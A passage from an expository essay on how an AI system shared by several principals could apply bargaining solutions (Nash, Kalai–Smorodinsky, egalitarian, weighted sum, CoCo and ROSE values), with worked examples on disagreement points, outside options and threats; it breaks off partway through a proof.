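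When the frontier runs from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0), Nash picks (0.5, 1) and Kalai–Smorodinsky picks (0.667, 0.667), a distance of √5/6, or about 0.37. Nash gives the second principal its best possible gain and the first principal half of its own. Moving to Kalai–Smorodinsky lowers the second principal's gain by a third of its maximum and raises the first principal's by a sixth of its maximum. For the two firms, the distance between the solutions is only 0.06.

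One of the less familiar rules Steinerberger examined, the equal-area rule, picks the frontier point for which a line from the disagreement point cuts the feasible set into two equal areas. By his measure, it lies almost exactly on a straight path from Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky. For the firms it gives A about 0.645 of the time, which offers a compromise to someone who sees merit in both solutions. He presents its closeness to that path as extra support for the rule, but lying between two other rules doesn't make it fair.

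### Three or more principals

Suppose a third firm, C, joins A and B, and the AI has time for only one project. One project benefits A and C, and the other benefits B and C. If a project is worth 1 to each firm it benefits and 0 to the other, the feasible set is spanned by (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The ideal point is (1, 1, 1), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires all three utilities to be equal. But C benefits from whichever project the AI chooses, so C's utility is always the sum of the other two. The three utilities can therefore be equal only if they are all zero, which means the AI does nothing.

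Allowing free disposal, meaning that the AI can lower one principal's utility without affecting anyone else's, for example by withholding results, helps a little. The rule then picks (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which the AI achieves by tossing a coin between the projects and withholding half of C's benefit. If the AI tossed the coin but withheld nothing, the result would be (1/2, 1/2, 1), which is better for C and no worse for A or B. Withholding C's benefit just to keep the fractions equal therefore violates Pareto optimality, the one requirement that seemed hard to argue against.

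Roth (1979), in *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games*, proved that no clever adjustment can fix this. With three or more parties, no rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity together. His proof, applied to the three firms, goes as follows:

1. With only the two projects above, every Pareto-optimal outcome gives C a utility of 1, because the AI should always carry out one of them.
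2. Now add a third project, which benefits A and B. The firms are in symmetric positions, and their utilities can add up to 2 at most. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, each gets 2/3.
3. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1) in both problems, and the feasible set has only grown. Restricted monotonicity therefore requires C to get at least 1, but it gets 2/3.

The proof doesn't use scale invariance, so giving it up wouldn't help. The example also weakens the case for restricted monotonicity. C did well at first because both projects happened to suit it, and it is not obviously unfair for C to lose that advantage when a project for A and B becomes available.

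*Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) studies a rule that always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome. The rule measures each principal's gain as a fraction of the most that principal could gain, and maximises the smallest fraction. Among the outcomes that achieve this, it maximises the second-smallest fraction, and so on. In the example it picks (1/2, 1/2, 1), so C keeps its full benefit. With two principals the rule agrees with Kalai–Smorodinsky. Haruo Imai derived it in 1983 from an extended version of Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms.

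Goel and Krishnaswamy also design a game that leads the parties to this outcome even if the designer doesn't know their utilities, provided the parties know one another's. They assume that each party's favourite outcome leaves all the others with nothing. C's favourite outcomes also benefit A or B, so the guarantee doesn't cover this example.

### Equal and proportional gains

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, took a different approach, which involves comparing the principals' utilities. The egalitarian solution is the best outcome at which all gains are equal:

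u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂ = … = uₙ − dₙ

A proportional solution fixes the ratios between the principals' gains instead of making the gains equal. The principals' gains are p₁t, p₂t, …, pₙt, where the positive numbers pᵢ are the same in every problem and t is as large as possible. If p₁ is twice p₂, the first principal always gains twice as much as the second.

For the two firms, the egalitarian solution is again x = 0.618, but only because the scales we chose give both firms an ideal utility of 1. In the capped problem, the egalitarian solution still gives A 0.618 of the time, because the cap does not affect the point where the gains are equal, while Kalai–Smorodinsky reduces A's share to 0.48.

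The egalitarian solution satisfies a much stronger monotonicity axiom than the earlier ones: if the feasible set grows in any way and the disagreement point stays the same, nobody loses. Kalai–Smorodinsky violates this axiom, because removing the cap on A would cut B's share from 52% to 38%. An AI that used the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give B a reason to lobby against removing the cap, even though removing it eliminates no options.

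Kıbrıs shows that, for two parties, only the egalitarian rule satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, a weak form of Pareto optimality and invariance to adding constants to utilities. We can set the disagreement point to (0, 0) and call the egalitarian solution (t, t). The square with corners (0, 0), (t, 0), (t, t) and (0, t) is symmetric, so a rule that satisfies symmetry and weak Pareto optimality must choose (t, t) from it. The feasible set contains this square, so by strong monotonicity both principals must get at least t in the full problem. If (t, t) is Pareto-optimal, it is therefore the only possible choice. The remaining cases require a further step.

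Under the egalitarian rule, principals can also settle their dispute in stages without changing the outcome. Suppose A and B first divide half of the system's time and then negotiate over all of it, with the first agreement as the new disagreement point. Both gain equally at each stage, so their total gains are equal and A still ends up with 0.618. Under the Nash solution, A would get 0.667 if the firms settled everything at once but only about 0.607 in these two stages. If principals expand an AI system over several years, the timing of their agreements can therefore change who gets what under Nash.

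A drawback of the egalitarian rule is that it satisfies only weak Pareto optimality, which excludes an outcome only if some alternative is better for everyone. If the AI can independently give A any utility up to 1 and B any utility up to 0.5, the egalitarian solution is (0.5, 0.5), even though the AI could raise A's utility to 1 without lowering B's.

We could let A have the extra utility, but then strong monotonicity fails, even with two principals. Call this the first problem, and consider a second in which the limits are 0.5 for A and 1 for B. A fully Pareto-optimal rule must pick (1, 0.5) in the first and (0.5, 1) in the second. Suppose the AI can then bring about both outcomes and any lottery between them. Strong monotonicity would require a utility of 1 for both principals, which the AI cannot provide. So developers who want no principal to lose when the AI's options expand must sometimes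 accept an outcome that is not fully Pareto-optimal.

### Maximising a weighted sum

Under equal weights, the weighted-sum rule gives A three quarters of the time. It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives except when there are ties, but it doesn't protect Q any better than the Nash solution does. The upgrade raises the highest total for the two hospitals from 1.5 to 1.7, at (1, 0.7), so Q loses again.

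As Kıbrıs notes, the sum also ignores the disagreement point and can leave a party below it. Restricting the choice to outcomes above the disagreement point prevents this, but a principal may still gain almost nothing. Suppose the frontier is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.01). The total is 1 at the first end and 1.01 at the second, so an equally weighted sum gives the first principal its best outcome and leaves the second with 0.01. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky both pick a point close to (0.5, 0.5).

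Steinerberger uses this kind of problem to show that the distance between the sum rule and either of these solutions is 1/√2 (about 0.707), nearly twice the distance between the two solutions. He connects the problem to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being who gains so much from others' sacrifices that maximising total utility would require sacrificing everyone to it. In this case, the monster's advantage is only 1%.

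In the firms' problem, the Nash solution gives 0.667, between the egalitarian rule's 0.618 and the sum rule's 0.75. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves formal versions of the claim that Nash is a compromise between the two ideals that puts more emphasis on the sum. Even so, the Nash division can be closer to the egalitarian division than to the one with the highest total, as it is for these firms.

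### Why the last two rules need comparable utilities

Doubling B's utilities changes the division of machine time under two of the four rules:

| Rule | A's share, original scales | A's share, B's utility doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.750 | 0 |

Each hour now seems to benefit B more, which changes the allocation in opposite directions under the two affected rules. The egalitarian rule gives B fewer hours, because B needs fewer to match A's gain. The sum rule gives B all the hours, because each hour seems to add more to the total when spent on B.

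Both responses make sense if B really does benefit twice as much, but neither does if the doubling is only a change of units. The egalitarian rule compensates the principal who benefits less from each hour, and the sum rule favours the one who benefits more. Both rules therefore require A's and B's utilities to be measured in comparable units. They don't require a common zero, because adding a constant to B's utility changes neither B's gain nor which outcome has the highest sum.

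Fixed weights and fixed proportions still require comparing gains between people. Equalising A's gain with twice B's original gain gives x = 0.828. This is also the proportional solution in which A gains twice as much as B on the original scales. Choosing units therefore amounts to choosing proportions, or weights in the case of a sum. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, explains that a rule whose outcome is unaffected by independent changes in each party's zero and unit is, by contrast, usually said to exclude comparisons between people.

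Developers could build a common scale by setting each principal's disagreement utility to 0 and its ideal utility to 1. On this scale the egalitarian rule becomes Kalai–Smorodinsky, and the equally weighted sum becomes relative utilitarianism. Both are scale invariant. But the scale assumes that every principal's best outcome is worth the same amount. Suppose a regulation prevents B from having more than half of the time. B's ideal utility falls from 1 to 0.71, so the rescaling multiplies B's utility by 1.41. Under the sum rule, B's share rises from a quarter to a half. B gains because it lost its best options, so the rescaled utilities are hard to defend as a comparison of how much the firms benefit.

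### Choosing among the axioms

The next table compares the rules when the AI can always lower one principal's utility without affecting the others. The comparison excludes ties in the weighted sum. The lexicographic rule is the one Goel and Krishnaswamy study. It agrees with Kalai–Smorodinsky for two principals.

| Rule | Pareto optimality | Symmetry | Scale invariance | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Restricted monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
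|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, two principals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, three or more | Weak only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lexicographic, three or more | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Egalitarian | Weak only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equally weighted sum | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

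Full Pareto optimality is usually worth keeping, because waste is hard to explain to the principal who loses by it. The egalitarian rule achieves it if the AI can always transfer some benefit from one principal to another, as it can with machine time. Where such transfers are impossible, developers have to decide whether to accept occasional waste to keep strong monotonicity.

Symmetry is reasonable when the principals have equal claims. If one firm paid for most of the system, a weighted Nash or proportional solution may fit better.

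Scale invariance is most valuable when nobody can say how one principal's gains compare with another's. States with conflicting political aims are probably in that position. Two hospitals that both measure the AI's benefit in patients treated may be able to compare their gains, and a scale-invariant rule would ignore that comparison. To use it, they would still have to agree that an extra patient treated is worth the same at either hospital.

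Independence of irrelevant alternatives is useful in practice when an AI has a huge range of possible plans. To apply Kalai–Smorodinsky, the AI must work out the best plan for each principal separately, even if it will never carry those plans out, and an error in any of these estimates changes the final outcome. Under Nash, errors about other plans do no harm as long as the AI correctly identifies the plan with the highest product of the principals' gains.

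Monotonicity matters most if the principals expect the system to improve and need one another's cooperation to improve it. Hospital Q has no reason to share its data for an upgrade that will leave it worse off. Restricted monotonicity removes this problem only for upgrades that leave everyone's best possible outcome unchanged, and many useful upgrades will change it for someone. If any principal can block an upgrade, the stronger monotonicity axiom is probably more valuable, provided the principals can agree on a common scale for their gains.

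## Choosing the disagreement point

The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all measure gains from the disagreement point. For firms A and B this point has been (0, 0), because we assumed that neither could use the AI system without the other's consent. Suppose instead that B can run a smaller system of its own that is as useful to B as a quarter of the shared system's time. B's utility without an agreement is then √0.25 = 0.5, so the disagreement point is (0, 0.5), and the Nash solution cuts A's share of the machine time from 0.667 to 0.411. Switching from Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky moved only about 5% of that time, so the disagreement point can matter far more than the choice of rule.

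For a disagreement point (a, b), the AI maximises (1 − v² − a)(v − b), where v is B's utility and 1 − v² is A's share. Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = [b + √(b² + 3(1 − a))] / 3

The next table shows A's share under each rule. The point (0.5, 0.5) represents a fair coin toss for the whole system, which is worth 0.5 to each firm.

| Rule | Disagreement point (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
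|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.631 | 0.411 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.630 | 0.406 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.323 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

When B has its own system, it refuses any division that gives A more than three quarters of the time. A's largest possible gain is therefore 0.75, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each firm about 54% of its largest possible gain. The egalitarian solution changes most, because B keeps the 0.5 it already has and the firms each gain 0.323. The weighted sum ignores the disagreement point and leaves B with a utility of exactly 0.5, so B gains nothing by sharing.

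### What would happen without an agreement

Developers could place the disagreement point in several ways. Some candidates depend on facts about the principals, and others on a stipulation.

| Candidate | What fixes it | Who would have to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds a system | How each principal would manage without one | Each principal, about itself |
| Each principal builds its own | The cost and quality of the separate systems | Each principal's engineers |
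| An arms race | How the separate systems would affect one another | Someone able to forecast the contest |
| The status quo | The situation before the talks | Anyone with reliable records |
| Each principal's worst outcome | A stipulation about which outcomes count | Someone who knows the AI's options and each principal's utilities |
| A lottery over who decides alone | A stipulation about the odds | Someone who knows how each principal values the others' favourite outcomes |

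The first candidate fits a system that no principal could afford alone. But principals often have alternatives. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI system. If they can't agree on what it should do, they may build separate, competing machines instead.

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, if an AI system has little effect on outsiders, parties who disagree can each run their own system and lose only the benefits of cooperation. Disagreement is more dangerous when the systems seriously harm others.

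Suppose each firm can build its own system, worth a quarter of the shared system's time. The disagreement point is then (0.25, 0.5), and A's share under Nash is 0.519. If each firm would instead have to spend half of its system's time countering the other's, the point falls to (0.125, 0.354) and A's share rises to 0.550. Both firms would lose the same amount of machine time in this race, but B would lose more utility, so the prospect of a race strengthens A's position. Between states, a race could also leave each side less time to make sure its systems are safe, as *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* warns. Setting the disagreement point would then require a forecast of how much the race would harm each state, and each would have reason to exaggerate how well it would fare.

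Separate efforts can cancel out. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor who is equally torn between two moral theories. Under one theory, she should fund a fertility charity, which would lead to two extra births, and under the other, a contraception charity, which would prevent two. If she gives half of her money to each, the result is no better under either theory than if she had done nothing, though buying malaria nets would have been better under both. Two AI systems with opposed goals could waste their principals' resources in the same way. The disagreement point where principals use separate systems would then be no better than the one where they have no system.

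The principals can often verify the status quo, but it may differ from what would happen if talks failed. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models bargaining between humanity and AI systems and distinguishes what each party would have if the other didn't exist from what it would have if they failed to agree. Conflict can make the second worse than the first, so a party may rationally accept an agreement that leaves it worse off than if the other didn't exist.

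The same can happen to our firms. Suppose A has a business that is worth as much to it as half of the shared system's time, while B has nothing. The business can't compete with AI, so it will close whether A shares the new system or B builds its own. The status quo is (0.5, 0), but the disagreement point is (0, 0.5). The Nash solution gives A 0.411, which is less than the 0.5 it started with, and A accepts because it would otherwise get nothing.

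If the AI used the status quo as the disagreement point, A would get 0.833. B's utility would be 0.408, and B would do better to leave and build its own system. To keep B in the agreement, the AI could give A at most 0.75. Protecting A's earlier position any further would require both a way to stop B from leaving and a moral argument that A was entitled to that position.

The status quo is the disagreement point if the AI runs under an earlier agreement that stays in force until every principal consents to change it. Each agreement then becomes the disagreement point for the next.

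### Income during talks and outside options

Suppose B's alternative is worth 0.5, as at the start. Its effect on the bargain depends on whether B can use it while the talks continue. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, study two versions of the alternating-offers model. In one, the parties settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down. As these pressures become negligible, both versions lead to the Nash solution, but with different disagreement points.

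Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain that the right disagreement point depends on what pushes the parties to agree. If it is impatience, the disagreement point is what they would get from an endless impasse. In wage talks during a strike, for example, that is what the employer and the workers each receive while the strike lasts. If it is mainly the risk that some outside event will end the talks, the disagreement point is what each party would get after such a breakdown.

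A party may also have an outside option, an alternative it can take only by choosing to end the talks. Under the outside-option principle, this option affects the agreement only if it is better than what the party would get by continuing to bargain.

If B already owns the small system and uses it during the talks, delay hurts B less, so the disagreement point is (0, 0.5) and A gets 0.411. If instead B has no system but could end the talks by signing an exclusive contract with another supplier, both firms get nothing during an impasse, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). The Nash solution then gives A a utility of 0.667 and B 0.577. Leaving would give B only 0.5, so A has no reason to give in to a threat to leave.

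If the contract were worth 0.7 to B, the threat would be credible. A would have to offer B a utility of 0.7 but no more, which would leave A with 0.51 of the time. If the AI treated 0.7 as B's disagreement utility, A would get only 0.267.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticise economists for routinely using outside options as disagreement points, and report a laboratory experiment in which the outside-option principle predicted better than this practice did. If two states continue their own AI programmes while they negotiate over a shared system, those programmes belong in the disagreement point. A possible alliance with a third state that would rule out the shared system is an outside option. An AI that confuses the two may recommend a division that one principal could easily improve on by negotiating.

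With more than two parties, one party's outside option can be a deal with only some of the others. *Bargaining with Outside Options* (Binmore and Eguia, 2017) reviews bargaining models, including ones with three parties, where two may be able to make a deal without the third. A principal's outside option then depends on what the others would offer it, so nobody can work it out from that principal's circumstances alone.

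The principle also has exceptions. Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* studies negotiations in which only one party can leave. In its example, a manufacturer can earn 10 by launching an inventor's product. Without a contract, they would split the 10 equally. But if an existing contract lets the manufacturer launch at any time by paying the inventor 9, there is an equilibrium in which the manufacturer would launch after any refusal and keeps only 1. It doesn't hold out for more because it expects further talks to bring no more than 1, and the inventor has no reason to offer more.

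So having an option can hurt the party that holds it when taking the option would give the two parties together almost as much as their best agreement. The outside-option principle is safer when taking the option would leave the other party with little, as in our example, where A gets nothing if B signs with another supplier.

In practice, impatience and the risk of a breakdown may both matter. Let λ be the rate at which outside events end the talks, ρᵢ the discount rate of party i, and bᵢ its utility after a breakdown. If the party gets nothing during an impasse, the formula that Binmore and colleagues give for its disagreement utility is

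dᵢ = λbᵢ / (λ + ρᵢ)

and its bargaining weight is proportional to 1/(λ + ρᵢ). Suppose B could start its small system only after a breakdown, and both firms' discount rates equal λ. B's disagreement utility is then 0.25 and A's share is 0.556. If breakdown is a much stronger pressure than impatience, A's share approaches 0.411, and if it is much weaker, A's share approaches 0.667. The AI would therefore need to know the principals' patience and how fragile their talks are, as well as their alternatives.

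### Stipulating a point

Sometimes there is no fact about what would happen without an agreement. For example, a company may have built an AI system for the public and plan to run it whether or not its users agree on what it should do. Someone then has to stipulate the disagreement point.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, face this problem when they apply the Nash solution to a person who isn't sure which moral theory is true. The theories take the place of the principals, and the person's confidence in each theory is its bargaining weight. But theories don't actually negotiate, so nothing in particular would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three kinds of stipulation:

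- Each theory gets the utility of its worst outcome, either among all available options or only among those on the Pareto frontier.
- A lottery puts one theory in charge, with odds equal to the person's confidence in each.
- The point comes from outside the bargaining problem. It could be the result of doing nothing, or of choosing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

They find none of these uniquely compelling. The choice between the first two doesn't matter when there are only two options and the theories disagree about which is better, because the Nash solution measured from the worst outcomes is then the same as the lottery over who decides. With more options, the results can differ. For our firms, A gets 0.667 when we measure from the worst outcomes, at (0, 0), and 0.631 when we measure from a fair lottery over who decides. The lottery's odds matter more, since A would get 0.447 if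 B had a two-thirds chance of deciding.

Setting the disagreement point at the worst outcome among all options lets irrelevant options change the result. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker is unsure whether only humans matter morally or all sentient creatures do, and receives four proposals.

| Proposal | Value if all sentient creatures count | Value if only humans count |
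|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are plainly not worth funding, so proposing them should not change the grant-maker's choice. Suppose the grant-maker finds the two theories equally likely. Without the rat proposal, the theories' worst outcomes are (10, 0), and the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease. With the proposal, the worst outcomes are (−50, 0), which reduces the influence of the theory that cares about rats. The product of the gains is now 60 × 10 = 600 for cash and 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication, so the grant-maker gives cash instead.

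The same thing can happen to firm A. Suppose the AI could delete A's records, which would give A a utility of −1 and B a utility of 0. If the disagreement point uses each firm's worst outcome, it moves to (−1, 0), and A's share drops from two thirds to one third.

For this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer to count only outcomes on the Pareto frontier. This excludes the rat experiments and the pointless deletion of A's records. But if B benefited even slightly more from the deletion than from having all the system's time, the deletion would be on the frontier, and A's share would again fall to a third. A powerful AI probably has many plans that are excellent for one principal and terrible for another, so this restriction offers only limited protection.

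A sufficiently bad disagreement point can also overwhelm the bargaining weights. Suppose someone has 99% confidence in a theory that assigns two options values of 1 and 0, and 1% confidence in a theory that assigns them 0 and 1. If the disagreement point is (0, 0), the Nash solution weighted by confidence is a lottery that picks the first option 99% of the time. If it is (−100, 0), the solution always picks the second, because both options are so much better than disagreement under the first theory that the difference between them matters little. A principal who paid for 99% of an AI system could lose influence in the same way, which gives the other principal a reason to deliberately make disagreement worse for them.

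A lottery over who decides is less affected by options that nobody would choose, because it depends only on each principal's favourite outcome. It can still be harsh if one principal's favourite outcome would ruin another. Using it also means the AI treats each principal as if they had a chance of taking complete control, which may be far from true.

Sákovics describes an approach that uses the disagreement point more thoroughly. It starts from a disagreement function, which gives a disagreement point for every feasible set and represents how open conflict would be resolved. The final agreement is the limit of a series of partial agreements. For our firms, suppose a fair coin toss would resolve any conflict:

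1. A toss for the whole system gives each firm an expected utility of 0.5, so they can discard any division that would be worse than this for either of them. A's share must now be between 0.5 and 0.75.
2. A toss to decide who picks from this range gives them expected utilities of 0.625 and 0.604. Discarding anything worse leaves A with between 0.625 and 0.636.
3. Repeating the process brings A's share to about 0.630.

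The result is almost the same as the Nash solution from (0.5, 0.5), but the firms never had to choose a bargaining solution. The assumption about how conflict would end determines the result. This approach is attractive if the principals can agree on that assumption more easily than on a set of axioms.

### Uncertain disagreement points

The principals may know what would follow a disagreement but not how it would turn out. Under the Nash solution, A's share would be 0.473 if B's own system were worth 0.4 to B, but 0.342 if it were worth 0.6. A modest error about B's alternative would therefore shift 13% of the machine time between A and B.

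Because utilities come from choices among lotteries, the AI can represent an uncertain alternative by its expected utility. Suppose B's system is equally likely to be as useful as half of the shared system's time or to fail completely. On average it is worth a quarter of the time, but B is risk-averse, so B's expected utility is 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.354, less than the 0.5 it would get from a certain quarter. If the firms settle before they know whether B's system works, the disagreement point is (0, 0.354) and each gets half of the time, so the uncertainty raises A's share from 0.411 to 0.5.

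The firms could also wait until they know whether B's system works. The next table compares their expected utilities, where waiting itself costs nothing.

| Rule | A, settling now | A, waiting | B, settling now | B, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.500 | 0.464 | 0.707 | 0.718 |
| Egalitarian | 0.413 | 0.405 | 0.766 | 0.758 |

Under the egalitarian rule, both firms prefer to settle now. Under the Nash solution, A wants to settle and B wants to wait. Waiting is wasteful because it exposes both firms to a risky division and B dislikes risk. They can avoid this by treating the expected result of waiting, (0.464, 0.718), as the disagreement point for a deal today. The Nash solution then gives A 0.474 of the time and B a utility of 0.725, so both do better than if they waited.

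Nash's rule can therefore create a dispute about timing even when the firms agree on the probabilities. This doesn't necessarily mean that uncertainty counts against the rule in general. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's list of axiomatic justifications for the Nash solution includes a 1990 paper by Youngsub Chun and William Thomson on uncertain disagreement points. In practice, the principals of a shared AI must decide whether to bargain before or after they test their alternatives, and a principal with a promising but unproven system may benefit from delay.

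## Dealing with threats

A principal can also move the disagreement point on purpose. A threat is a commitment to harm another principal if talks fail, made to get a better agreement. For example, the prospect of an arms race between firms A and B raised A's share of the machine time, so A would have a reason to threaten a race even if it did not want one.

### Nash's game with threats

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's bargaining theory to cases where the parties can make threats. In the first stage of Nash's game, each party commits to a fallback, the action it will take if talks fail. Together the fallbacks determine the disagreement point. In the second stage, the parties know both fallbacks and state their demands, which leads to the Nash solution for that disagreement point.

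Each party therefore chooses its fallback for its effect on the agreement. Suppose A considers a slightly harsher fallback, which would lower its own disagreement utility by a and B's by b. If the gains from agreement are g₁ for A and g₂ for B, the change helps A when

b/g₂ > a/g₁

So a threat benefits the party making it if it would hurt the other party more, when the losses are compared at the rate at which one party's utility can be traded for the other's along the frontier. At the division the firms would agree on without a race, giving up one unit of B's utility would yield 1.39 units for A. The race would lower A's disagreement utility by 0.125 and B's by 0.146, which is equivalent to 0.20 units of A's utility.

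Every agreement lies on the Pareto frontier, so if a change in the fallback helps one party, it hurts the other. The parties therefore have directly opposed interests in the first stage, and all equilibria of that stage lead to the same agreement.

Nash's game also requires the parties to carry out their threats if talks fail, even if they would then rather not. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) give the two-stage game a firmer basis by formalising a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue. They then apply similar reasoning to parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem.

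### One threat, three results

Suppose two principals, Alice and Bob, measure their utility in money and can pay each other. Apart from these payments, only Bob has a choice to make. With payoffs written as (Alice, Bob), he can cooperate, which gives (80, 20), act in his own interest, which gives (0, 41), or harm Alice, which gives (−60, 35).

Cooperation creates the most money, 100 in total, and Alice and Bob can use payments to divide it in any way. The frontier is therefore a straight line on which each unit of utility Bob gains is a unit Alice loses. If the fallback gives Alice a and Bob b, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all split the gain over the fallback equally, so Alice gets 50 + (a − b)/2 and Bob gets 50 + (b − a)/2.

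| Rule for the fallback | Fallback | Alice | Bob | Alice pays Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob may threaten | (−60, 35) | 2.5 | 97.5 | 77.5 |
| Bob's fallback must be what he would choose for himself | (0, 41) | 29.5 | 70.5 | 50.5 |
| Alice pays only what makes Bob willing to cooperate | (0, 41), with no further split | 59 | 41 | 21 |

If Bob harmed Alice instead of acting for himself, he would lose 6 and she would lose 60. Bob gains half the difference, 27, by threatening to do this. If Alice gives in, he never has to take the loss of 6.

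### The CoCo value

In 2013, Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai published a general formula for the first of these results, called the cooperative–competitive or CoCo value. It applies to two parties who can make binding agreements and pay each other. The formula divides each outcome into a shared part, in which each party gets half of the total, and a competitive part, in which one party gains what the other loses.

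| Bob's option | Payoffs | Shared part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | (80, 20) | (50, 50) | (30, −30) |
| Act for himself | (0, 41) | (20.5, 20.5) | (−20.5, 20.5) |
| Harm Alice | (−60, 35) | (−12.5, −12.5) | (−47.5, 47.5) |

The CoCo value adds the best shared part to the result of a contest over the competitive part. Here the best shared part is (50, 50), and Bob wins 47.5 in the contest by harming Alice, so the value is (2.5, 97.5). If Alice could act too, the contest would be a zero-sum game, and each party would count on the most it could guarantee itself there. Kalai and Kalai argued that the major earlier solutions for bargaining with threats all agree with this value when payments are possible. They also showed that it is the only rule for two parties that satisfies five axioms:

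- Efficiency: the parties' values add up to the largest available total.
- Shift invariance: adding a constant to one party's payoffs adds it to that party's value and leaves the other's value unchanged.
- Payoff dominance: if one party does at least as well as the other in every outcome, its value is at least as high.
- Redundancy: adding or removing an action that only duplicates other actions, or a random mixture of them, changes nothing.
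- Monotonicity in actions: a party never loses by having more actions.

For Alice and Bob, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose Bob can only harm Alice, but Alice has a button that overrides his action and produces (2.5, 97.5). Whether or not she presses it, Bob finishes exactly 95 ahead. If we add 95 to all of Alice's payoffs, the two always do equally well, so by payoff dominance they have equal values. By efficiency these add up to 195, so each is 97.5. Removing the 95 again gives (2.5, 97.5).
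2. Now give Bob his other two options. By monotonicity, he still gets at least 97.5.
3. Take away Alice's button. By monotonicity she gets no more than before, and the largest total is still 100, so Bob still gets at least 97.5.
4. Bob can't get more than 97.5 either. In the original problem he is never more than 95 ahead. If we add 95 to Alice's payoffs, she is never behind, so she gets at least half of 195. Without the 95, this is 2.5.

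When both parties act, the proof also uses the redundancy axiom, because they may need to choose their actions at random.

The value rewards Bob for finding worse things to do to Alice. If he could inflict another 100 of harm on her without losing any more himself, he would get 147.5 and Alice would finish at −47.5. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, attributes this to monotonicity in actions. At the start of the proof Bob can do nothing except harm Alice, so she has good reason to press the button. Once he has other options, she may reasonably refuse to pay him what she would if he had none. Diffractor compares this to Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel can count on a sensible opponent to swerve. If the car is given a steering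 wheel, the opponent will demand that this driver swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes the driver worse off.

### Fallbacks that are equilibria

Diffractor proposes to accept a party's fallback only if it is that party's best response to the other party's fallback, so neither would want to switch if talks broke down. Bob's fallback then has to be (0, 41), because he prefers 41 to 35. Splitting the remaining 59 equally gives (29.5, 70.5).

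If both parties act, the fallbacks must form an equilibrium. Diffractor recommends correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal assigns each party an action and neither gains by deviating from it. A traffic light works this way. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and choosing randomly between two correlated equilibria produces another correlated equilibrium.

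Unlike the CoCo value, this rule has no set of axioms that singles it out. It keeps efficiency and the equal split of the surplus but gives up continuity, the requirement that tiny changes in payoffs have only tiny effects. If Bob came to enjoy harming Alice enough that the harmful option was worth slightly more than 41 to him, that option would become his best fallback, and Alice's result would drop abruptly from 29.5 to about −0.5. A commenter on Diffractor's essay makes a related objection, that the rule gives parties a reason to change their own preferences before they bargain. The rule is also ambiguous when a harm wouldn't change Bob's own payoff, because he'd be indifferent about including it in his fallback and the rule doesn't say whether he would.

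Diffractor points out that most games have many correlated equilibria, so the parties must first bargain over which one to use as the fallback. In Chicken, for example, each driver will favour an equilibrium where the other swerves. Diffractor also points out that with more than two parties, what a group can achieve depends on whether the outsiders cooperate with one another or fight, and the rule does not specify which to assume.

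### The ROSE value

Diffractor later developed a rule under which Bob's ability to harm Alice doesn't affect the outcome in this example. Alice pays Bob just enough to make him willing to cooperate. Cooperation gives him 20 and he could get 41 on his own, so she pays him 21. The result, (59, 41), is the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value.

When only Bob acts, five axioms lead to this result. Two of them are efficiency and redundancy. The third is that each party gets at least what it can guarantee itself, and the fourth is that Bob never loses by gaining options. The last, threat resistance, requires that nothing change if Bob acquires buttons that destroy any amount of Alice's utility or his own, at no further cost to him. The proof starts from a simpler problem and changes it step by step:

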